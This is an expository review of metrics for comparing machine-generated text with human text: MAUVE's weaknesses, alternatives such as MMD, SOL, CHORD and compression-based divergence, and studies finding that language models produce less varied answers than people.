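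The human comparison is much larger than Liu and colleagues' blind study, but it covers only two algorithms, GUARD and an adaptive version of contrastive search. Two algorithms are enough to find out which one readers prefer, but too few to test a metric well, because a random guess would match the readers' choice half the time. To validate MAUVE on these models, researchers would need human ratings for many combinations of model and decoding algorithm, as in 2021.

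None of these studies includes the large commercial models that most people now use. The models they tested often make mistakes that a reader notices within a few sentences, which makes the models easier to rank. Tutone and colleagues found that readers rated stories by five recent models about as highly as stories by people. On such texts, a metric would have to predict preferences that have little to do with obvious errors, and the correlations from GPT-2 are not evidence that MAUVE can do this.

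## What MAUVE's embeddings miss, and the distances built to replace it

MAUVE's agreement with readers depended on which model supplied the embeddings, so it matters which differences between texts those embeddings capture. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined this with stress tests, in which they damaged good texts in known ways and checked whether the score fell. These tests need no human ratings because the damaged texts are obviously worse.

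One test split 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each into two halves and scored one half against the other. A collection scored against itself gets exactly 1, so any change would lower the score and the test would be too easy. In every text of one half, the test then replaced ten consecutive tokens, about 4% of the text's length, with either random tokens from the vocabulary or the original ten tokens in a random order.

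| Change to each text | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa | MAUVE with ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
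| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE's default, ten random tokens at the start of a text lower the score by 1.3%, which is less than its standard deviation over five runs. Ten random tokens at the end lower it by 99.4%, almost to the minimum, although a reader would reject both texts. With RoBERTa or ELECTRA embeddings, the score falls wherever the random tokens appear.

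### Why the end of the text counts most

The hidden state that MAUVE takes from the last token depends on *attention*, which gives each earlier token a weight, so it can reflect the whole text only as far as these weights allow. When He and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers for two paragraphs, GPT-2 Large's fell mostly on nearby tokens, while RoBERTa's fell on particular tokens regardless of distance.

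Two paragraphs are a small sample, but later experiments support the explanation. Liu and colleagues inserted one off-topic sentence at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise clean texts and embedded them with Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model from Alibaba. When they used the state at the last token, the response was 16.4 times as strong to a sentence at the end as to one at the beginning. The problem therefore comes from using the last token, not only from GPT-2's age.

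Cutting off the ends of texts exposed a related weakness. With GPT-2 embeddings, the score dropped sharply at the first cut, then stayed about the same as He and colleagues removed more text. GPT-2's last state apparently captures that a text stops abruptly, but not how much is missing. With RoBERTa embeddings, the score kept falling as the cuts grew.

MAUVE failed to detect when whole sentences had changed places using GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings, but succeeded with ELECTRA's. In one example, a biography describes how a Norwegian criminal joined the wartime resistance, and the scrambled version mentions the German invasion only near the end. He and colleagues left the last sentence of each text in place so that GPT-2's sensitivity to endings wouldn't affect the result. They suggest that ELECTRA did better because it was trained to spot tokens that another model had replaced. They found ELECTRA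 the best of the three overall, and it also agreed best with the 2021 human ratings.

But a sensitive embedding can push MAUVE to the bottom of its scale. With ELECTRA's embeddings, MAUVE scores between 0.010 and 0.032 for random tokens in all three positions, which leaves little room for worse damage. It also penalizes missing articles and prepositions more severely than the other metrics do. Kornhardt and colleagues had the same problem with *mean pooling*, which averages GPT-2's states over all tokens. MAUVE then fell close to zero when stray formatting markers made up 10% of a text, and it no longer distinguished moderate from severe corruption.

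### Weak embedding models and short windows

Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACTG-ARL* that small sentence-embedding models can inflate MAUVE scores and hide differences in quality. They work on synthetic text that imitates private documents without revealing anything about the people in them, and they note that earlier studies in this field often computed MAUVE with such models.

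A weak embedding model may give a scientist's abstract and a vague imitation on the same topic such similar embeddings that they end up in one cluster. Franca and Tong cite the *data-processing inequality*, the general principle that processing two collections in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them. If an embedding model gives two different texts the same embedding, no later calculation on the embeddings can tell them apart.

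Embedding only the start of each text also hides differences. Hu and colleagues found that earlier studies often used only the first 128 or 256 tokens. In their own test data, scientific abstracts averaged about 300 tokens and clinical notes about 450, so a 128-token window would cover 43% of an average abstract and 28% of an average note. They used a longer window and stronger embedding models suited to each subject.

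### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Replacing the clusters is another way to change MAUVE. The Fréchet distance, which image researchers use under the name FID, summarizes each collection of embeddings by a normal distribution and measures the distance between the two. If each embedding were a single number, the squared distance would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each collection. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a covariance matrix takes the place of σ. The version called Fréchet-BERT distance uses BERT's embeddings.

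The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings. Suppose each story's embedding is a single number, and human stories are split evenly between −1 (sad) and 1 (happy). A system produces stories at 0 three quarters of the time, and at −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, even though none of the system's stories has the same embedding as a human story.

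*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares texts pair by pair. It needs a *kernel*, a formula that turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Here σ sets how far apart two texts can be and still count as similar. The squared discrepancy is

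MMD² = average k within the human texts + average k within the machine texts − 2 × average k between the two

If both collections come from the same distribution, a human text is on average as similar to a machine text as to another human text, and the terms cancel. In the example, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within the human stories, 0.645 within the machine stories and 0.532 between them. MMD² is 0.568 + 0.645 − 2 × 0.532, or about 0.15, so MMD detects the difference that the Fréchet distance misses. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are equal.

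MMD also avoids MAUVE's all-or-nothing treatment of neighboring clusters, because similarity falls gradually with distance. But its result depends on σ, since a very large σ makes all texts look alike and a very small one makes each text resemble only itself. Liu and colleagues set σ to the median distance between human texts they had set aside, and used that value for every system they compared.

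### SOL: comparing every token state

The metric SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) keeps all the token states instead of reducing each text to one embedding. Kornhardt and colleagues treat a text as a cloud of points, one per token, and a collection of texts as a set of clouds.

*Optimal transport* measures the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. This takes a lot of computation in many dimensions but is simple on a line, where the best plan pairs the points in sorted order. SOL therefore reduces the points in the clouds to single numbers in two steps called slices.

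1. Pick a random direction and project every token state onto it, so that each token becomes one number. Sort the numbers within each text.
2. Multiply the sorted numbers by a set of random weights and average the products, so that each text becomes one number.
3. Sort the human texts' numbers and the machine texts' numbers, pair them in order, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat with many random directions and weights, average the results, and take the square root. A constant then adjusts for the number of dimensions.

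In this invented example, each side has two three-token texts, and the random weights are −3, 0 and 3.

| Text | Projected tokens, sorted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Human 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 4 |
| Machine 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Machine 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The sorted human values are 2 and 4 and the machine values are 0 and 2, so both squared differences are 4. Every text has a plain average of 2, so mean pooling would show no difference in this direction. SOL shows one because the machine's clouds are narrower.

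By default, SOL uses 1,024 random directions, 1,024 sets of weights and 5,000 texts per side. The comparison takes about a second on one graphics card. Computing the hidden states takes longer, 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream, a larger model whose state at each position depends on the text before and after it. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream because states from left-to-right models still respond unevenly to errors in different positions. For Dream, they raise the numbers of directions and sets of weights to 8,192 each.

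SOL was tested on changes with a known effect. It rose when random tokens at the beginning of texts were replaced, which MAUVE did not detect. Another test replaced a growing share of 3,000 web texts with copies of a single text. SOL rose sharply, while generation perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9. A third test used news articles about world affairs and sport. SOL rose when the sports articles were removed and when two further topics were added, so it responds to both missing and extra kinds of text.

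Kornhardt and colleagues prove that SOL is zero only for identical collections, provided that the embedding model never gives two different texts the same last state. Other researchers have proved that this condition almost always holds for models like GPT-2. However, the proof that the distance is above zero doesn't show that the embedding makes important differences large, as a useful embedding must. For example, GPT-2's last state differs between a clean text and one with a garbled opening, but MAUVE misses the damage because the difference is too small to move many texts into other clusters.

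### CHORD: embeddings under a prompt about coherence

CHORD is designed to magnify differences in coherence and the ordering of ideas. Liu and colleagues insert each text into a prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word". They run Qwen3.5-27B on the prompt without generating an answer and take the hidden state at the last token from the third-to-last layer, a vector of 5,120 numbers. The model would use this state to produce a one-word answer about the whole text, so it should contain information about whether the ideas fit together. CHORD then compares the human and machine collections with MMD.

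The prompt also reduces the dependence on position. In the test with the off-topic sentence, the response was 1.7 times as strong at the end as at the beginning, compared with 16.4 times for the plain last token.

It helps only if the model can follow it. Liu and colleagues made 40 sets of damaged texts, with several kinds and degrees of damage, and counted how many of the sets each embedding method distinguished from harmless rewrites.

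| Embedding method | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt about coherence | 38 | 2 |
| Prompt that only asks for the meaning in one word | 30 | 2 |
| Last token, no prompt | 29 | 2 |
| Mean pooling, no prompt | 26 | 18 |

With GPT-2 XL, the coherence prompt produced a reliably stronger response to harmless rewriting than to damage in 27 of the 40 sets. Combining CHORD's prompt with MAUVE's usual kind of embedding model would give a worse metric than averaging the states.

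### Nine kinds of damage against harmless paraphrase

The most important part of CHORD's evaluation is the comparison between damaged texts and harmless rewrites, because a metric that reacts to every change would pass a simple stress test but could not tell good texts from bad ones. Liu and colleagues took 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit posts, and made nine kinds of damaged copy and one kind of harmless copy.

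A language model introduced four kinds of damage by rewriting up to three sentences in each passage to contradict an earlier claim, reverse a cause and its effect, break a transition or drift to another topic. One broken transition reads "His suicide suddenly made more sense, but the moon is made of green cheese." Simple programs introduced the other kinds by reordering sentences, shuffling words within sentences, repeating sentences, or inserting sentences from diffusion models or unrelated documents. The language model also made the harmless copies by paraphrasing up to three sentences.

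The table shows the results for the strongest version of each change. Each score is the number of standard deviations a distance lies above the typical distance between two human samples. A dagger (†) marks a response reliably larger than the response to paraphrase. The MAUVE columns use the frontier integral, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Change | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with ELECTRA | MMD with MiniLM | CHORD |
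|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 25.6† |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 84.3† |
| Broken transition | 21.0 | 3.7 | 33.3† | 331† |
| Topic drift | 18.9 | 2.4 | 4.9† | 79.7† |
| Reordered sentences | 24.5 | 13.7† | −0.3 | 358† |
| Shuffled words | 1.1 | 72.5† | 0.4 | 740† |
| Repeated sentences | 56.5† | 89.7† | 18.9† | 857† |
| Sentences from diffusion models | 35.8† | 81.2† | 69.5† | 1150† |
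| Sentences from other documents | 44.9† | 76.2† | 62.5† | 1082† |
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 6.0 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE responds about as much to paraphrase (27.3) as to contradictions (27.6), so a response doesn't mean that a text has become incoherent. With ELECTRA embeddings, it hardly responds to either, but it detects reordered sentences, as in the earlier stress tests. MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, detects changes of topic but not scrambled order. Only CHORD separates all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase.

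The figure of 27.3 probably overstates how much paraphrase itself affects MAUVE. If paraphrasing caused the response, more of it should have had a larger effect, but the response was 27.8 when the language model paraphrased one sentence per passage and 27.3 when it paraphrased three. One contradiction scored 32.2 and three scored 27.6, while reordering or shuffling a tenth of the sentences by program scored about 1 or less. GPT-2's last state may instead reflect something that all the model-edited passages share, such as their formatting or the way they end. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by having the language model copy the sentences unchanged. Even if this is right, MAUVE failed to separate the damage from the harmless edits.

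CHORD's advantage is also smaller for subtle errors. When only one sentence per passage was changed, reversing a cause scored 6.5, not reliably higher than paraphrasing. Some of these edits would still read as coherent, such as changing "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time." Smaller embedding models missed some of the subtle errors, and Qwen3.5-9B never separated reversed causes from paraphrases.

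CHORD's embedding model and the model that edited the passages both belong to the Qwen family, which is a further concern because models can favor or recognize text from related models. He and colleagues showed this for generation perplexity with GPT-2 Small as the scoring model. Text by a version of GPT-2 Small got a lower perplexity (21.1) than text by two larger versions of GPT-2 (about 24.4), although larger models generally write better. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the edits with a Mistral model. CHORD separated 11 of the 12 sets of model-edited texts from paraphrase, compared with 10 of 12 before, so the shared family does not explain its result.

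An ordinary LLM judge can detect the same damage. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to rate the coherence of each passage from 0 to 10 and compared the average ratings. The judge separated all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase, although it responded much less strongly to contradictions than CHORD did (16.2 against 84.3). CHORD's advantage over a judge is that it compares whole collections, but this experiment doesn't test that advantage because none of the nine kinds of damage removes variety across a collection.

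CHORD also takes more time and memory than MAUVE. Embedding 500 texts took 46.5 seconds and 54.2 GB of graphics memory, compared with 2.1 seconds and 5.1 GB for GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-2B model to imitate the embeddings of CHORD's larger model. It needed 5.3 seconds and 7.1 GB and still detected all nine kinds of damage, though it responded less strongly to contradictions and reversed causes.

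### Jeffreys coding divergence: no embeddings at all

Franca and Tong use data compression to avoid choosing an embedding model. A good compression program gives short codes to common patterns and long codes to rare ones, so it best compresses text that resembles the text it was fitted to.

Suppose an alphabet has three letters. In human text, a, b and c have frequencies of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the best code uses 1, 2 and 2 bits. In a system's text, the frequencies are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the best code uses 2, 1 and 2 bits. Human text averages 1.5 bits per letter with its own code and 1.75 with the system's code. The extra 0.25 bits are the KL divergence from the human distribution to the system's.

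*Jeffreys coding divergence* applies this idea to real text. It fits one compressor to human text and another to generated text, using context-tree weighting, which predicts each byte from the bytes just before it. It then measures how many extra bits per byte each text needs when compressed with the other's compressor. Human text needs many extra bits if the system rarely writes what people write (Type II error), and generated text does if people rarely write what the system writes (Type I error).

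The compressor uses only short stretches of text, so it should respond to unusual spelling, words and phrases, but hardly at all to a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last. Its scores for the nonsense samplers show this limit. Periodic-400 scored 3.972, far worse than any trained model, but Mirror-5000, which draws common tokens at random and repeats them, scored 0.479, barely worse than the diffusion model CoBit-M at 0.456.

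### What changes when the distance changes

Franca and Tong scored the same sets of 1,024 web texts with six distances. The six include *Gradient Moment*, which uses a model's parameter gradients instead of its embeddings, and the *energy distance*, which compares the average distance between texts from different collections with the average distances between texts from the same collection. Lower scores are better for all of them except MAUVE, where higher is better.

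| Source | MAUVE | Gradient Moment | Jeffreys coding divergence | Energy distance | Fréchet distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right language model | 0.925 | 6.1 | 0.113 | 0.411 | 372.2 | 0.047 |
| RePlaid (diffusion) | 0.871 | 9.6 | 0.136 | 0.393 | 368.8 | 0.033 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 0.896 | 1.7 | 0.080 | 0.433 | 396.9 | 0.112 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 0.827 | 10.7 | 0.117 | 0.810 | 372.2 | 0.050 |
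| LangFlow (diffusion) | 0.818 | 9.9 | 0.179 | 0.213 | 371.9 | 0.098 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 0.307 | 19.3 | 0.456 | 2.393 | 716.3 | 0.341 |
| Mirror-5000 (nonsense) | 0.006 | 72.9 | 0.479 | 11.191 | 707.7 | 0.214 |

Four models each come first in at least one column. The energy distance puts LangFlow far ahead of MDLM, Jeffreys coding divergence and MMD put MDLM clearly ahead, and MAUVE hardly separates them. SOL and CHORD, tested by their developers on other samples, both place LangFlow somewhat closer to human text. A researcher who reported only one distance could therefore justify ranking either model ahead of the other.

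The Fréchet distance barely separates most of the trained models, and it ranks Mirror-5000 slightly ahead of CoBit-M. Part of the problem may be that 1,024 texts are far too few to estimate the covariances well. BERT's smaller version produces 768 numbers per text, so the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries.

MMD ranks Mirror-5000 well ahead of CoBit-M here. It did worse on news sentences, where it scored Mirror-5000 (0.407) better than MDLM (0.489) and every other trained model except LangFlow. Franca and Tong advise checking that a new metric ranks such nonsense last, but MMD failed that check in their own benchmark.

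### Does the embedding matter more than the distance?

The six columns differ in both the distance and the representation of the texts, so they can't show which one causes the disagreement. Franca and Tong therefore also varied each separately. With the same embedding model, MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, the energy distance and MMD ranked the systems almost identically. Changing the embedding model moved the diffusion model ELF-M from second place to ninth.

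Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their damaged texts. They paired four kinds of embedding with four distances and counted how many of the nine kinds of damage each pair detected. GPT-2 embeddings detected three, whether paired with MAUVE's clusters or with MMD, the distance CHORD uses. Qwen embeddings under the coherence prompt detected all nine, even with MAUVE's clusters.

The agreement is convincing because the two groups used different evidence, one comparing rankings of real systems and the other counting detected errors. The data-processing inequality also supports their conclusion. Human ratings support it less strongly. On the 2021 ratings of human-likeness, replacing MAUVE with SOL on states from GPT-2 Large raised the worst-case correlation from 0.857 to 0.881, the smallest possible increase with eight systems. Switching SOL from GPT-2 Large to Dream raised it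 further, to 0.952. But the same switch raised MAUVE's correlation only from 0.857 to 0.881, so the better embedding model didn't help both metrics equally.

Embedding a text also involves several separate choices. CHORD changes the model, the prompt and the layer, and SOL changes how many token states represent a text. Using a newer or larger model is not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues tried three modern embedding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none distinguished reversed causes from paraphrase, even when instructed to represent the text's logical coherence.

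The distance still affects how many texts a developer needs. Liu and colleagues found that MMD detected contradictions with fewer texts, and with less variation between samples, than the Fréchet distance or MAUVE's clusters. Kornhardt and colleagues found that SOL changed much less with the number of texts than MAUVE did. The embedding limits which errors a metric can detect, and the distance affects how reliably it detects them in a sample of a given size.

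### Tests by the people who built them

So far, the evidence for SOL, CHORD and Jeffreys coding divergence comes mainly from the teams that developed them. The results may still be correct, and all three teams have published their code, but developers naturally choose tests that suit their designs. CHORD does best on damage to coherence, the quality named in its prompt, and Liu and colleagues describe this test as a diagnostic for coherence, not a complete stand-in for real errors. SOL detects changes at the start of a text, which MAUVE is weak at detecting, and it was built partly to fix that weakness.

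In the 2021 MAUVE paper's experiments, RoBERTa and GPT-2 embeddings gave nearly identical rankings. Another group's stress tests later found that the two react very differently when the opening of a text is damaged.

The obvious next step is to run these distances on each other's tests, which needs no new human ratings. Running SOL and Jeffreys coding divergence on CHORD's damaged and paraphrased passages would show whether they can tell incoherence from rewording. Running CHORD on a collection that gradually fills with copies of one text would show whether it detects lost variety as SOL does.

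## When is resemblance to human text the right goal?

MAUVE, SOL, CHORD and Jeffreys coding divergence all measure how far a system's texts are from a collection of human texts. A developer who uses one of them to choose between systems assumes that the closer system writes better. Pillutla and colleagues name coherence, creativity and fluency as the main criteria for open-ended text, but MAUVE instead measures resemblance to human writing, which has these qualities only some of the time.

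### The case for the human distribution

Evaluators who compare a system's outputs with a collection of human texts don't have to decide which output is right. Human stories about a wedding may be funny, bitter or sentimental, and a system scores well if it produces each kind about as often as people do. Evaluators also don't have to list the qualities of a good story in advance, because the collection already reflects how people handle grammar, tone and plot.

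The target also penalizes both implausible text and missing variety. A system can maximize its average per-text score by repeating its best text, but it can reach a distance of zero from human text only by writing everything that people write, in the same proportions.

The goal also matches how developers first train language models. Training on human text lowers test-set perplexity, and therefore KL(P‖Q). A distribution-level score measures how closely the model's output still resembles that text after a decoding algorithm is applied.

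### Why good writing can score badly

Collections of human text contain bad writing, and a system loses points for leaving it out. Suppose a fifth of a web collection is spam, and system G never writes spam but writes everything else in exactly the human proportions. With exact probabilities and c = 5, its MAUVE score is 0.75. Now suppose the collection has no spam, and system H matches it except that a fifth of its output is spam. H's divergence curve is the mirror image of G's, so H also scores 0.75. The curves would show that G omits text and H adds it, but not whether the omitted text was worth including.

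A developer could filter bad writing out of the collection first, but that requires a definition of bad writing, which the comparison with human text was supposed to make unnecessary.

The choice of human texts for comparison matters even when all of them are well written. A system that writes careful encyclopedia prose will be close to Wikipedia and far from Reddit stories. Pillutla and colleagues used separate human collections for web text, news and stories. For stories, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on the same Reddit dataset that supplied the human texts, so the model could learn that forum's style. A model trained on published novels might write better stories but get a lower score.

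Researchers who collect new human texts usually give recruits the same instructions as the models, which may make the recruits' answers more uniform. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) instead compares the sentences that models select with those that people marked while reading, without being given a task. It is also getting harder to be sure that people wrote the texts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected answers to three prompts from crowd workers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

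Chatbots are a further problem because their developers deliberately train them to write differently from web pages. Asked how to learn programming, a good assistant gives a direct, organized answer, while a web page might include the author's life story and advertisements. The assistant's answers can be more useful and still be far from the web collection, so the distance mostly reflects a difference in purpose. Replies that skilled people wrote to the same requests would be a fairer comparison.

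Even with such replies, it isn't obvious that an assistant should vary as much as a group of people. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (*NoveltyBench*, 2025) point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car will give the same answer, while a group will name many cars. They ask whether a model should resemble the group or the consistent individual, and note that medical and legal uses need consistency. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) concludes that creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions mostly reward variety, except where users want a personalized answer. The human distribution is therefore a more natural target for stories than for advice.

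### What a score for a whole collection can't show

MAUVE compares collections of texts, so it can't identify individual bad texts. If people write happy and sad endings equally often and a system writes 90% happy ones, the system writes too many happy endings, even if every story is good. A developer can look for common defects by reading the clusters that contain far more machine texts than human ones, but those clusters may also contain good stories. Deciding whether to show a user a particular text requires a score for that text, for example from an LLM judge.

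MAUVE can also fail to detect when an output is unrelated to its prompt. Suppose a system continues the openings of a soup recipe and a flood report, both well, and someone then swaps the two continuations. If the metric embeds only the continuations, the score stays the same, apart from the randomness of k-means, because each continuation has the same embedding and each cluster has the same number of texts. The same holds if someone shuffles all 5,000 continuations.

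Pillutla and colleagues avoid this in principle by embedding the prompt and continuation as one text. A flood report that turns into a recipe can then land in a cluster with few human texts. The mathematics supports this choice. Let x be a prompt, y a continuation, and P(x) the probability of the prompt, which is the same for people and the system. The divergence between the two distributions of whole texts is

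KL = Σ P(x) KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))

where the sum runs over prompts. With exact probabilities, comparing whole texts is the same as comparing the continuations of each prompt separately and averaging the results. Comparing continuations alone mixes all the prompts together first, so errors on different prompts can cancel out.

In practice, embedding the prompt helps less than the formula suggests. MAUVE's default embedding changes little when the start of a text is damaged. The prompt is at the start, so a prompt that doesn't match its continuation may have little effect on the score. A developer can test an embedding model by shuffling the continuations among the prompts and seeing how far the score falls.

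The samples also contain only one continuation per prompt. A system that always wrote the same story for a given opening could still produce 5,000 stories as varied as people's, because the openings differ. It could score well even though a user who asked for ten versions of one story would get the same story ten times.

### Comparing several outputs with several references

To detect this kind of repetition, a metric needs several machine outputs and several human ones for the same input. Chan, Ni and colleagues (2024) developed such metrics in *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* and tested them on descriptions of images and videos. People describe different parts of the same picture. In one example, five human captions of a kitchen scene variously mention a red robe, a man in jeans and the direction in which two people are looking. A captioning model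 called VLP produced "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man" in all ten samples.

Their *triangle-rank* metrics can use any distance between two texts, such as 1 minus the METEOR score. The metrics form every triangle with two captions from one source (people or the model) and one from the other, and check whether the side joining the two captions from the same source is the shortest, the middle or the longest. If people and the model write the same kinds of captions, each result should occur about a third of the time. The score adds up how far the three shares are from ⅓, so it runs from 0 to 4/3, and lower is better.

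In an invented example, two human captions are a distance of 0.6 apart, and a model writes the same bland caption twice, 0.4 from each human caption.

| Triangles | Number | Same-source side | Other two sides | Rank of same-source side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions and one model caption | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | Longest |
| Two model captions and one human caption | 2 | 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 | Shortest |

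The shares are ½, 0 and ½, and the metric is 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is about 0.67. The bland caption would score better than a human one on ordinary average distance (0.4 against 0.6), while the triangles show that the model repeats itself and that its caption lies between the human ones.

Chan and colleagues found such a reversal with real models. VLP scored better than CLIPCap on METEOR, but CLIPCap scored better on the triangle-rank version, because its captions stayed accurate when a higher temperature made them more varied. In a controlled test, they mixed human captions of a video with captions of other videos and varied the number of distinct captions in the set. METEOR changed only with the share of correct captions, while the triangle-rank version changed with both correctness and variety. With five captions on each side, MAUVE barely distinguished the models' captions from human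 ones, because five texts are too few for k-means.

This approach suits stories better than matching does. A new plot doesn't count against a system if it is no further from the human stories than they are from one another. But when nearly all stories are about equally far apart, the ranks are probably almost random, and the metric would need many stories per prompt to detect a difference.

Few datasets outside image and video description have several references per input. Chan and colleagues also ran no comparison with human ratings. They argue that people are poor at judging distances between distributions, and that the underlying distances already agree well with human judgments. The second argument is weak for open-ended tasks, where METEOR agreed poorly with human ratings.

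### Do current models write less varied text than people?

Low variety can mean that one model repeats itself, that different models resemble one another, or that models produce a narrower range of text than people do. Only the last is directly about resemblance to human text, and measuring it requires human outputs.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared responses from five open models with equally sized samples of human responses on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and each ran at two temperatures. The study converted every response to an embedding. It counted a human response as *reached* if at least one model output lay within a fixed distance of it, and a model output as *in range* if at least one human response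 lay within that same distance. It used a separate human sample to measure how well people reach one another's responses.

| | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses reached by models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Human responses reached by models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Human responses reached by other people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
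| Model outputs in range, both temperatures | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
| Other people's responses in range | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

The models' outputs fell within the range of human responses more often than people's own did, but they covered only about half as many human responses as the human sample. In MAUVE's terms, the models made few Type I errors and many Type II errors, so a reader who judged one output at a time would see nothing wrong. The models did worst on the more unusual human responses. Pooling the outputs of several models helped less with each model added, and the pool still covered fewer human responses than the human sample did.

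This method also identifies the human texts that a model misses, which MAUVE's score can't do. The fan fiction that one model reached had more dialogue and was more likely to feature the books' own characters and places. The passages it missed more often included characters from outside the series and used sentence fragments.

The results for rope uses and unrelated words are the most convincing, because people and models did nearly the same task. The fan fiction comparison is weaker. The models wrote complete stories on request, while the human texts came from a fan fiction site where people wrote for other fans. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could account for some of the difference in fragments and endings. Stories with nearby embeddings also weren't always similar. Judges found clearly similar events in only 32% of the pairs that counted as matches, compared with 42%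 of the closest human pairs. The measured gap also depends on how close two texts must be to count as a match. With a strict limit, models covered 36% as much of the human fan fiction as people did, and with a loose limit they covered 70% as much.

NoveltyBench tests how often a model repeats itself when different users ask for the same thing. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten independent answers to each of 1,100 prompts from 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025. A trained classifier grouped answers together if someone who had seen one would gain nothing from seeing another, so a story with only the names changed didn't count as new. The classifier's decisions matched human labels on 79% of test pairs.

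| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 |

Larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones in the same family, but some of the smaller models' variety came from poor answers. Llama 3.2 scored below GPT-4o on a measure that counts quality as well as variety.

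Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. In the published examples, GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023 all five times, while the eight people named eight different cars. All eight worked or studied at one institution, so the comparison probably understates how much people in general differ.

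When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave answers about as varied as the human group's. So the models could produce other answers, but users who each ask once would still tend to get the same one.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, and measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

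The study had no human answers for comparison. Its only reference point was the similarity between answers to different requests, usually 0.1 to 0.2, and the paper now cautions that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues computed a stricter baseline from the answers of 43 open models, which Jiang and colleagues had also tested. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between the 25 models.

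Some of the effect remained after this check. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of all same-request pairs did, even with a sampling method intended to add variety.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images were rarer. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

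People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. A model that wrote "time is a river" exactly as often as people do would have no Type II error, no matter how tired the metaphor is. To find out whether the models overuse it, we would need human answers to the same request.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares a group of models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers varied much less than people's, even after the analysis controlled for similarities between the models and differences in answer structure.

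All three studies with human answers found that people varied more than models, although the studies used different tasks and measures. Most of the tasks call for a word, a phrase or a short text, and no study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence is therefore good for short creative answers from models of 2024 and 2025, but weaker for long stories and for the newest assistants.

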